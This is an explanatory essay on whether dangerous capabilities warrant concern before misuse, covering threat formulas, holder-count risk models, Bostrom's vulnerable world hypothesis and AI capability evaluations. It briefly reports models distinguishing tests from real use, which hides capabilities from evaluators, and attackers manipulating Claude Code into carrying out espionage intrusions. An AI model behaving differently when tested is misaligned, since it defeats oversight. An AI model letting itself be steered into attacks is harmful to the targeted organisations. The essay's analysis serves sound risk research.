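# Whether a dangerous capability is a reason for concern even if no one misuses it

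## What it means for a dangerous capability to exist

A dangerous capability is the power of a person, a tool, a discovery or an AI system to cause severe harm, or to enable someone else to cause it, whether or not anyone uses that power. The idea comes up in biology when an experiment shows how to make a virus spread more easily, in software engineering when someone finds a way into a program that millions of people run, and in international politics when a neighbouring country builds a new weapon. AI companies now test their systems for such capabilities before release. People in all these fields disagree about whether a capability alone is a reason for caution when nobody is known to intend harm, and if so, what kind of reason and how strong.

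Suppose a laboratory has a system that finds exploitable flaws in widely used software, such as web browsers or hospital record systems. It has found flaws that the software's makers don't know about. No one has used the system to attack anything. The laboratory's staff don't want to, and as far as anyone can tell, no outsider has gained access to it. Some people would already call this a danger, while others would say that nothing has happened. They may disagree about facts or values, but they may also just be using a few words differently.

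### Capability, threat and risk

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The laboratory's system, for example, may find dozens of flaws when an engineer gives it a program's source code and a week of computing time, but none when it has only the finished product. A capability in this sense is a potential. *FUSE*, a framework for testing language models (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes its own scores in the same way, because actual harm also depends on where someone deploys the model, what the user intends and what filters are applied to the output.

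Intention is the aim of doing harm. Opportunity is what someone needs in order to act on that aim, such as a login to the laboratory's system, a network connection to the hospital, and enough time before somebody notices. A vulnerability is a weakness in a target that a capability can exploit. The flaw in the hospital's software is one, and it was there before the laboratory built anything. A threat is an actor with both the ability and the intention to cause harm. The laboratory is not a threat because it doesn't intend harm, and neither is a criminal gang that wants to extort the hospital but has no way in. If the gang gains access to the system, it becomes a threat, even though its intention and the system are unchanged.

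People often confuse risk with a risk source. Risk is the probability of a harm taken together with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) borrows its definition of a risk source, or hazard, from ISO, the international standards body: anything that could create a risk, either by itself or together with other things. According to the same paper, regulators of advanced AI look for risk sources in a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do, as distinct from what it could do) and its affordances (roughly, what it has to act with, such as an open internet connection).

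*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) classes capabilities as risk sources, not as risks. It describes a method from computer security called Factor Analysis of Information Risk, in which an analyst estimates how often someone tries an attack, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be, then combines the three. In an invented example, attackers try the hospital twice a year, succeed one time in ten and cost it $5 million each time they succeed, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. The laboratory's system could leave that figure unchanged, raise it or lower it with the same capability, depending on who uses it. If no one uses it, the expected loss stays at $1 million. If the attackers had it, their success rate might rise to one in two and the expected loss to $5 million. If the makers of the software had it first and repaired the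 flaws it found, the success rate might drop to one in fifty and the expected loss to $200,000.

### Singer's formula

Defence analysts use something shorter. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces their rule that threat is capability times intent to an article that J. David Singer published in 1958, during the Cold War. Singer's own version was about perception:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

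Because perceived threat is the product of capability and intent, it falls to zero if either one does. Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted to reduce capability by having states transfer their weapons to United Nations custody instead of dismantling them. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat eventually fell to zero because the Soviet Union's collapse removed the intent, even though the capability remained.

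In the laboratory case, the formula gives a perceived threat of zero if everyone who can reach the system certainly means no harm, however capable the system becomes. But the absence of past attacks does not show that intent is zero, because the intentions of whoever might reach the system next are still unknown. If an analyst puts the chance that such a person would attack at one in fifty, the product is small, but a system ten times as powerful would bring ten times the perceived threat, even if nobody's intentions changed.

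An analyst with no basis for "one in fifty" can only give a range, from no threat up to the full size of the capability. Assuming the worst means setting intent at one, which makes perceived threat equal to capability. In international relations, Tang's *Fear in International Politics* finds only two basic positions on how states should cope with fear arising from uncertainty about others' intentions. One, held by offensive realists, is that states should assume the worst. Tang also argues that neither position follows from the other assumptions of the theories that include it. If that is right, the formula doesn't determine what number to use for an unknown intent, and people who agree on every fact about the laboratory could still use different ones.

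The formula has other limits. Both factors are estimates, so the perceived threat can be zero while a real one exists. The factors are also not independent. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, complained that models of relations between states generally left capability out, although common sense suggests that capability and intent strongly influence each other. A gang that had never thought of attacking hospitals might consider it after hearing that the system exists. Finally, the formula has no term for unintended harm. Jackson and colleagues find a related gap in computer security methods, which were designed around human attackers and do not account for an AI system acting on its own.

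### Five senses of "exists"

The laboratory has a working system and knows it. People also say that a dangerous capability "exists" in situations quite unlike that one.

In the weakest sense, a dangerous capability exists if it is possible in principle. Before the laboratory opened, the hospital's software already had flaws, and nothing about computers ruled out a machine that could find them. But nobody could exploit the flaws yet, and people may not even have suspected that such a machine could work. A great many terrible capabilities exist in this sense, and no one will ever have most of them.

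Then a research group publishes a demonstration in which its small program finds one real flaw in one old browser. People now know that a program can do this, although nobody else yet has a system nearly as good as the laboratory's. Attackers and browser maintainers both learn that the search is worth paying for, and they shift their effort towards it.

A capability can also be present in a system that people already use without anyone having discovered it. For example, the laboratory's model might be able to find flaws even though the laboratory trained it to do ordinary programming and never asked it to look for them. Bengio and colleagues use the term emergent capabilities for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. The same report finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from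 real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. In Singer's terms, the estimated capability is zero and the estimate is wrong. A model may also have an ability that nobody had thought possible, so a capability can exist in this sense before anyone has published a demonstration of it, and not every capability passes through the five senses in order.

Once the laboratory tests the model and sees what it can do, someone holds the capability, whether that is two engineers or a staff of two thousand. One can then ask what they intend. Locks and passwords restrict access to the model, and its holders have to decide what to do next.

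Last, the laboratory might sell access to the system, or publish its weights, the trained parameters that anyone could then download, run and alter. Many people would then have the capability. For some level of skill, this has already happened. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges existing models capable enough to be useful to attackers, including for sophisticated cyberattacks. At this stage, the chance of misuse depends on the intentions of everyone who has the system, rather than those of a single holder. If one holder in 10,000 would misuse it, the chance of misuse with a single holder is one in 10,000; with 10,000 holders who decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. These figures are only illustrative, since real holders are not independent and nobody knows the true rate.

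Much of the argument about whether a capability is "new" comes from these differences. Two people can both be right when one says that the flaws were always there for anyone to find and the other says that no one had a machine that could find them until last month.

### A category of its own

At least one large catalogue of AI risks lists dangerous capabilities separately from their misuse. The AI Risk Repository, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gathers more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into 24 subdomains. One subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers AI systems that develop, access or receive capabilities that increase their potential to cause mass harm, including cyber-offence, weapons development and deception. Separate subdomains cover people who use AI to carry out cyberattacks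 or build weapons, and AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. The laboratory's system would fit the capability subdomain before anyone had done anything with it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed experts using the same categories, explains why dangerous capabilities are listed separately from weapons and cyberattacks. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, while dangerous capabilities covers harm that could come about through misuse, misalignment (an AI system acting against human intentions) or accident. The paper acknowledges that the two overlap, and that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Dangerous capabilities are therefore listed separately because the same capability can lead to harm in several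 ways, which is compatible with thinking that the capability would be no cause for concern if all of them could be prevented. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, includes a similarly conditional company statement under dangerous capabilities. Google's safety framework of May 2024 says that a model able to acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself might pose large risks "if misused".

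### Three claims in one question

"No one misuses it" can mean that no one has misused the capability yet, or that no one ever will. Partly because of this ambiguity, asking whether an unused capability is a concern conflates three claims that need different support.

One reason for concern is that the capability makes later harm more probable. In this case, "no one misuses it" has to mean that no one has misused it yet. The claim is empirical, and it could turn out false of the laboratory's system if the makers of the software end up using it more than attackers do. Jackson and colleagues sort the relevant evidence into experiments, records of past incidents and expert judgement, and are not very satisfied with any of them. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are much better at showing whether a capability exists than how likely anyone is to use it or with what result. Incident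 records often leave out what part AI played, and experts struggle without data to calibrate their judgements. Attackers might also have found the same flaws with tools they already had. The risk a new tool adds beyond that is called marginal risk, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that it is often difficult to establish a shared baseline for measuring it.

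In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They rated dangerous capabilities joint highest for expected severity. Assuming that organisations and governments added no new AI-specific precautions, the experts' average probability that dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years was 21.5%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers caution that such figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The category also includes harm through misuse, so the figure is weak evidence of how much danger would remain if no one misused these capabilities.

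A different claim is that exposure to the capability is bad in itself, even if no harm ever comes of it. Philosophers assess this claim using hypothetical cases in which no harm results, since surveys of probable harm and counts of incidents do not bear on it. In one such case, the laboratory keeps its system for a year and then deletes it, nothing happens in the meantime, and the hospital's patients never hear of it. Those who think the patients might still have a complaint about that year usually appeal either to pure risk, which is a risk that someone imposes on others and that never turns into harm, or to domination, which is being subject to someone's unchecked power, even if they never use it.

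The remaining claim is that the capability gives someone a practical reason to act before anyone has identified an attacker. It does not follow directly from the other two, because it depends on the action's drawbacks and on whether the action will still be possible later. Someone could believe that the laboratory's system makes attacks more likely and still think that the drawbacks of locking it away would be too great. Even someone who doubts that the system makes any difference could want the laboratory to tell the software's makers about the flaws, since sending an email takes little effort. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty the evidence dilemma: policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

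AI companies already treat some dangerous capabilities as a reason to take precautions before anyone misuses them. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, nearly all of their published frontier safety policies, which set out how they will manage severe risks, include triggers for capabilities relevant to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A test that finds such a capability can set off a trigger even if no attacker has been identified. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Whether the companies were right to do so depends on the drawbacks of the safeguards and on what would have happened without them, which no one could observe.

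## The case for caution when no attacker is known

The AI companies that added safeguards in 2025 had no known attacker to point to. Someone defending them could argue from what a capability makes possible and how many people might come to hold it:

1. Someone who used the capability could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.
2. Many people may come to hold it.
3. A small share of them would use it to cause that harm.
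4. Nobody can tell beforehand who those people are.
5. Safeguards take longer to build than attacks.

If all five premises are true, anyone who waits for an attacker to appear will start building safeguards too late. That is a reason to start now, or to stop the capability from spreading, even though nobody can name the person who would misuse it. The strength of that reason depends on the capability, and for some dangerous capabilities one or two of the premises are far from true.

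### Testing the premises

Catastrophic harm is much more plausible for some capabilities than for others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, and lists new bioweapons and drone swarms among the developments that very fast technological progress might later bring. Catastrophe is less plausible from the laboratory's flaw-finding system because, although an attack on a hospital's software could kill patients, engineers can usually restore software from copies. Biology is more worrying because an engineered organism could copy itself and spread worldwide at low cost and without heavy industry, as Sotos (2017) notes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*.

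So far, very few people have held the most destructive capabilities. Sotos puts the number for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Weapon designs are comparatively well known, but he counts only people who could also obtain the weapons and deliver enough of them to end a technical civilisation. To estimate how many people might someday be able to exploit a genetic technique that dangerous, he searched eight years of papers on genetic techniques in PubMed, a medical research database, and found about 180,000 authors with at least five each. These people have relevant skills, but he says far fewer actually engineer organisms. His later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), counts people who could hire the scientists and buy the equipment. If that cost $50 billion, two dozen people and families could afford it, and if it cost $1 billion,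 2,755 could. A fall in price would therefore give more people the capability even if nobody learned anything new.

Nobody has measured what share of capable people would carry out such an attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) argues that people's characters and circumstances vary so much that, for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. This seems right, but the fraction must depend on the action. More people would extort money from a hospital than would release a plague that might kill their own families, so a rate taken from ordinary crime would be far too high for the worst cases.

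Would-be attackers are hard to identify mainly because they are rare. Suppose a screening test catches 99% of would-be attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, testing a million people will flag about 10,000 innocent people. Testing the hundred employees of a single laboratory would flag about one innocent person, whom a security officer could interview. Bostrom therefore thinks screening could help in the first few years after a discovery, while a technique still needs special equipment and training, but he expects it to help much less once an average person can use the technique.

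Sotos treats it as a truism that defence lags behind attack. That is too hasty, but he also gives specific reasons to believe it of biology. Unless people can be vaccinated in advance, doctors must detect an outbreak and identify the agent, and others must then develop a remedy, test it, make perhaps billions of doses and get them to patients before the disease takes hold. A different attack might require a different remedy. The case is less clear for software, because its makers can use the laboratory's system too, although a hospital may be slow to install their patches.

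### What the number of holders does

Suppose that N people hold a capability, that each has a chance q of trying to use it harmfully in any given year, and that an attempt succeeds with chance s. The chance that a particular holder carries out a successful attack in a particular year is then qs, and the chance that they don't is 1 − qs. Over T years there are NT such holder-years. If they are all independent, the chance that every one of them passes without a successful attack is (1 − qs)^(NT), so the chance of at least one is

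1 − (1 − qs)^(NT)

Let qs be one in a million and T ten years. With 1,000 holders, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 1%. With a million holders it is over 99.9%, although each of them is exactly as unlikely to attack as before. The result is also very sensitive to qs:

| Holders | qs = one in a billion | qs = one in ten million | qs = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
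| 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Sotos uses the same formula, with a single yearly chance per holder that also covers accidents. If that chance is one in a million, the median time before civilisation ends is 3.8 years with 180,000 holders and 251 years with 2,755. Nobody knows whether one in a million is the right figure, and at one in a billion the 3.8 years would become about 3,800. Bostrom's "one in a million" doesn't establish the figure, because he is describing a share of people and the formula uses a yearly rate. If one holder in a million would attack at some point in a given decade, and would certainly succeed, then qs is only about one in ten million.

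The formula also assumes that holders act independently, and they may not. The technique may have a hidden defect, or the kind of person who can master it may never want to use it for harm. If there is a 50% chance that nobody would ever try, the risk from a million holders falls from over 99.9% to about 50%, and adding more holders can't raise it further. The risk from 1,000 holders also halves, to 0.5%. These figures partly reflect a lower average rate. To keep the average at one in 100,000, suppose qs is equally likely to be zero for everybody or two in 100,000 for everybody. Then 1,000 holders still bring a risk of about 1%, but a million still bring only about 50%. Doubt that applies to all holders at once therefore matters most when there are many of them.

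Sotos remarks that civilisation's chances get worse if the yearly rate of attack per holder varies around its average. This is true if the rate differs between holders. If one holder in a million is certain to attack within a year and the others never would, the average is one in a million, but civilisation has no chance of getting through the first year without an attack. If every holder had that average rate, the chance would be 37%. The remark doesn't hold if all holders have the same rate and it is uncertain what that rate is, because this kind of uncertainty makes survival more likely for a given average.

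The number of holders also affects which precautions are worth trying. Making each holder half as likely to attack successfully would halve the risk from 1,000 holders but leave the risk from a million above 99%. To reduce the risk from a million holders to 1% over ten years, each holder's chance of a successful attack would have to be one in a billion per year. Sotos reaches the same figure for an imagined future in which about a million hospital workers engineer viruses to treat cancer, and he thinks such a low rate may be impossible "given human nature".

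### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper presents the best-known version of this reasoning, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

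In his main example, "easy nukes", Bostrom supposes that a nuclear bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery, instead of material that is very hard to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". If bombs had been easy to make, Szilard would have struggled to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and explaining would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the banned students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and put everyone under strict surveillance. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario.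 In the pessimistic one, society breaks up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which he thinks we are in now, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no world body can reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have very diverse motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

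Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A capability could also be harder to use than the glass-and-battery bomb and still destroy civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend that year making a biological agent that would kill billions in a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

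The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups can do more and more damage. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see anyone produce a data series showing this trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who says that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the trend is obvious, but it is weaker against Bostrom, who needs only one exception. A trend in lethality per dollar is also a poor guide to what people could do with a capability that someone else has paid to develop and then given away.

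In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. He argues that engineers build each technology out of earlier ones by testing and adjusting, so researchers could map which inventions lead to which and spot the dangerous ones before anyone reaches them. Bostrom partly accepts this. He says that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. But it is unclear how much warning such a map could give, and Ćirković mostly puts the burden of proof on those who think mapping is impossible.

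Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual can change in size. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of it, so resisting them would shrink it, while mass surveillance, even if well-intentioned, might make it grow. His main illustration is a character in a Liu Cixin novel, which is not evidence of how often this happens. Bostrom expects shrinking the residual to help little. Nobody knows how many willing people a given catastrophe would require, and it might be anywhere from one to several hundred or more. Halving the residual helps only if that number is in a fairly narrow range, so he guesses that it would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

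Bostrom's proposed remedy has upset people most. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when somebody seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) see Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic sign so far of where accepting security thinking uncritically can lead. They object to treating risks as threats. A threat involves a direct path to harm, while a risk involves only conditions that might make harm possible, and there is almost no limit to the conditions a government might then want to police. They also worry that the job of protecting "humanity" will go to a global security elite pursuing its own interests.

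A commenter replying to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another critique, points out that Bostrom's case for surveillance is conditional, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks the probability is 5% should therefore give the case about a twentieth of its full weight. This answers the charge that Bostrom simply recommends the system, but not Hobson and Corry's worry about who would run it. Bostrom acknowledges that his paper has almost nothing on the downsides.

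Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that focusing on particular sources of catastrophe draws attention away from failures that interact. A sufficiently complex society could become fragile enough to collapse without anyone inventing a black ball. If so, watching for dangerous capabilities would miss part of the danger, but the capabilities would be just as dangerous.

### Capabilities, intentions and the security dilemma

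Military planners have a rule that resembles the five-premise argument. They prepare for what an opponent could do, even if they think it has no wish to do it, which amounts to setting intent at one in Singer's formula. An election or a coup can change a government's intentions in a day, but a navy takes years to build, so a country that waits for hostile intentions before it starts building may start too late. Intentions are also harder to observe than ships, and easy to lie about.

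The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the classic analysis of what can go wrong with this rule. In the security dilemma, one state arms because it fears another, and the other sees the new weapons, applies the same rule and arms in turn. Both end up less safe, although neither wanted a war. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. If defence is easier, or if a state can arm in ways that are visibly useless for attack, it can protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

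Nuclear history includes examples of this danger and of a way to reduce it. As Bostrom recounts, many scientists justified their work on the American atomic bomb by the danger that Nazi Germany would get one first. They carried on after Germany's defeat, and four years after the war the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The two sides' arsenals eventually peaked at about 70,000 warheads. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis than later plans did. Missile submarines then helped to reduce the risk of war because an attacker could not hope to destroy them all, so neither side had much to gain by firing first. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track. In this scenario, which he calls "safe first strike", whoever attacked first would suffer relatively little harm, so each side's fear of being attacked could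 be enough to start a war.

The many-holders formula is of little use here because it treats q as fixed for each holder, whereas in a crisis the chance that a state attacks depends on what it expects the other state to do. The risk can be high even with only two holders who have ordinary motives. Bostrom notes that the same technology would be far less alarming if the two states felt about each other roughly as Finland and Sweden do. A government that treats a neighbour's capability as a threat may worsen relations and so raise the probability of the attack it fears. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, similarly warns that treating dangers to all of humanity as matters of national security could make them worse.

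The objection is stronger against some precautions than others. If the laboratory locks up its flaw-finding system and sends repairs to the hospital, nobody else becomes less safe. If a government responds to the same system by building its own and collecting flaws in other countries' software, those countries have reason to do the same. The case for caution therefore supports the laboratory's precautions much more clearly than the government's.

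### Rare attacks and failed programmes

Attacks that kill large numbers of people are rare, and capable groups have tried and failed. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese religious sect. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, recounts that the sect used the nerve agent sarin three times within a year. An assassination attempt in March 1994 failed when the equipment malfunctioned. An attack on the town of Matsumoto that June killed seven people, and one on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed thirteen and injured more than 5,500. The sect also had a biological weapons programme. According to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, it was the most extensive ever uncovered outside a state, and it failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on key insiders to study the sect's difficulties in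 producing both kinds of weapon.

Aum's failures suggest that s, the chance of success, was low even for an organised group that was trying hard. But the group existed, and Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not put it off, so q, the chance that someone tries, was not zero. Bostrom adds that both Aum and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. If difficulty stopped such people, a tool that removes the difficulty is a reason for concern, although experiments have to test whether a given tool does so.

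It is hard to estimate a yearly rate of attacks from this history because there are so few cases. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, Aum's and the anthrax letters sent to American media and Congress in 2001. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* also stresses the shortage of cases. Even a long record without a catastrophe would leave a wide range of rates possible. Suppose, generously, that all 180,000 of Sotos's authors could have caused a catastrophe throughout the eight years he searched, and that none did. By a standard statistical rule, those 1.44 million holder-years would rule out a yearly rate above about two in a million per holder with 95% confidence, but they would be compatible with either one in a billion or one in a million. At one in a million, a successful attack would be nearly certain within ten years if there were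 a million holders.

### Worst cases and probabilities

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking*, thinks that people who reason about nightmare scenarios have usually stopped reasoning about probability. They imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. He complains that this habit considers only one side of the costs and benefits, demands proof that the nightmare is impossible, and treats ignorance as a reason for action. It can also support opposite conclusions. Before the Iraq war, one could argue for invading because Saddam Hussein might otherwise use nuclear weapons, or against invading because it might set off violence across the Middle East. Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, cites the "1% doctrine" attributed to US vice president Dick Cheney as a clear example of worst-case thinking. It held, roughly, that the government should treat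 a 1% chance of a terrible attack as a certainty.

Someone who relies on the five premises can mostly agree with this. Suppose 1,000 people have a capability, the chance of a successful attack within ten years is 1%, and the attack would kill ten million people. The expected number of deaths is 100,000. Treating the attack as certain, as the 1% doctrine in effect does, would give ten million, a hundred times too many, and dismissing the scenario as a nightmare would give zero. On this view, precautions are worth taking only as long as they prevent more harm than they cause.

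But the reply works only if somebody has a usable probability. A reader commented under Schneier's essay that nobody has one for nearly unique events, and that inventing a distribution can be worse than admitting ignorance. This is the most serious difficulty with the many-holders calculation. If qs might be anything from one in a billion to one in a million, the risk from a million holders might be anything from 1% to near certainty, and the calculation can't narrow that range. People who would ignore the danger are also guessing, though, because they assume qs is very small. We can still use the calculation to compare policies. At any given rate, and leaving aside any doubt common to all holders, a capability is much safer with 1,000 holders than with a million.

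Schneier also says that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. He is thinking of new security measures, but releasing a new capability is also a change, so by his rule a laboratory that wants to give its system to everyone would have to justify the release.

### Whether the same reasoning would forbid science

Much useful knowledge could help someone do harm. Chemistry students learn about poisons and explosives, and Sotos remarks that the ability to cure genetic disease is also an ability to cause it. If a small chance of terrible misuse were enough to stop research, very little medical research could go ahead.

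The five premises apply with full force only when a capability could cause severe harm and many people could hold it. Millions of people know some chemistry, and a few of them use it to kill, but one person with an ordinary chemistry education can't do anything close to catastrophic harm. Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development would do enough harm to count as an existential catastrophe. He prefers to hold back particular lines of work, such as research into enriching uranium with lasers, where he can't see how slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for making bombs easier to build.

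The hard cases are techniques that do a lot of good but could also do enormous harm. Suppose the capability with 1,000 holders and 100,000 expected deaths over a decade also yields a treatment that saves 20,000 lives a year. Over that decade, a ban would prevent 100,000 expected deaths but lose the 200,000 lives the treatment would have saved. Requiring a licence might halve the risk, saving 50,000 lives in expectation, while the delay would lead to only 1,000 deaths. With a million holders, expected deaths would be nearly ten million, and the lives lost to even a ban would look few by comparison. These numbers are invented, and in practice people can usually estimate the lives saved by a treatment much better than they can estimate qs. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who considers only possible misuse, but it leaves open how much weight to give a large harm whose probability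 nobody knows.

### An attacker who appeared later

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that someone had used its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the company's evaluations had already shown its models' cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that it noticed the suspicious activity in mid-September. SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025) says that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and manipulated Claude Code into doing 80–90% of the work of the intrusions. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the targets included government agencies, technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers,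 and that the attackers breached a small number of them.

The order of events fits the argument for caution. Tests found a capability before Anthropic knew of this group's campaign, and then an attacker turned up and used it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, anyone who said in early 2025 that nobody would use such a model for serious intrusions was wrong. The published details come from the company, which had the best view of what happened but also an interest in how people understood it.

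One case can establish that something happens, but not how often. Estimating q requires knowing how many people had access to equally capable models and how many of them tried something similar without anyone noticing. The case is also weak evidence of how much difference Claude made, since a state-sponsored group could presumably have hired people to do the same work, perhaps more slowly. Espionage against 30 organisations is serious but not catastrophic, so it doesn't show that anyone would use a far more destructive capability. The attackers came from a category that could be identified in advance, state-sponsored hackers, but that didn't enable the company to keep them out.

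The attackers were also using a model that Anthropic could monitor, which is how the company noticed them. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer could have seen what they were doing. More cases have come to light since. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware, tags Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 with 37 labels of the kind Anthropic gave the espionage group. The labels don't show how much harm each group did or what it could have done without AI, but they make it harder to dismiss the 2025 campaign as a one-off.

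## How well capability measures risk

The Claude Code case is evidence against the belief that nobody would misuse such a tool, but many people who reject the argument for caution don't hold that belief. They say that concern should depend on risk, and that capability is only one factor in risk. On this view, the hospital learns very little about how worried to be from the fact that the laboratory's system finds forty flaws a week.

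Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". They point out that a better test score doesn't translate directly into more harm, because harm also depends on the attackers and their targets. AI can also help attackers by making single steps of an attack more likely to work, allowing more attacks in the same time, enabling less skilled people to carry them out, or helping to coordinate the stages. The mix of these effects differs from one kind of attack to another, and a single score can't track them all. Jackson and colleagues also doubt that the tests measure capability well, since one score may combine distinct abilities, and a test stops being informative once the best models all score near the top.

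Jackson and colleagues say that leaving out attackers and targets can make a capability measure underestimate risk as well as overestimate it, though people often cite the omission to play down a danger. A model with a mediocre score could greatly increase risk if it supplies the one thing that attackers lacked.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge scores alone are a poor guide to which model would be most useful to an attacker. Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial language models on chemistry and biology. They separately measured what each model disclosed about hazardous subjects, how reliably it refused when a simulated attacker kept pressing, and how usable its output was when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they refused, and the models that refused most reliably gave answers that were no less usable when they did comply. External filters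 that silently dropped some requests also changed the ranking of models by expected harm.

Risk also depends on what the attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares expertise, money, equipment and materials to rungs of a ladder. A model can add missing rungs, but the harm becomes feasible only if the ladder then reaches high enough. An explanation of uranium enrichment is almost useless to a person without centrifuges but may be quite useful to a state with a civilian nuclear industry. CSIS calls a skill a dangerous capability only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". This definition is narrower than the usual one. It has the odd consequence that a model could gain or lose a dangerous capability without anyone altering it, because attackers' access to equipment had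 changed.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never receives, so a developer couldn't stop the model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

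Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same of biological weapons. Information about pathogens is already on the internet, they argue, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most questions an attacker would ask along the way would be about ordinary biology. The two therefore want most defences to be outside the model, where attackers use its output, such as in email scanners. Their exceptions include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it makes sense to intervene sometimes in the model and sometimes elsewhere, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

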